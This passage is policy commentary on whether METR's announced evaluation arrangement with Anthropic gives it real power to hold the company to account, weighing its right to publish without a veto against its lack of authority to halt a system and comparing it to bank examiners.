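SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't hold Anthropic to account because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The terms came out a month later, and METR's right to publish without a veto addresses part of the criticism, since Anthropic couldn't legitimately keep an alarming conclusion secret.

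The objection about authority is harder to answer. The auditor in the table at the start could have the system shut down, but under the announced terms METR can only inspect and report. And because Claude doesn't depend on METR's work, Anthropic could end the arrangement without making Claude perform worse, although the company's reputation might suffer. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but those examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't dismiss them.
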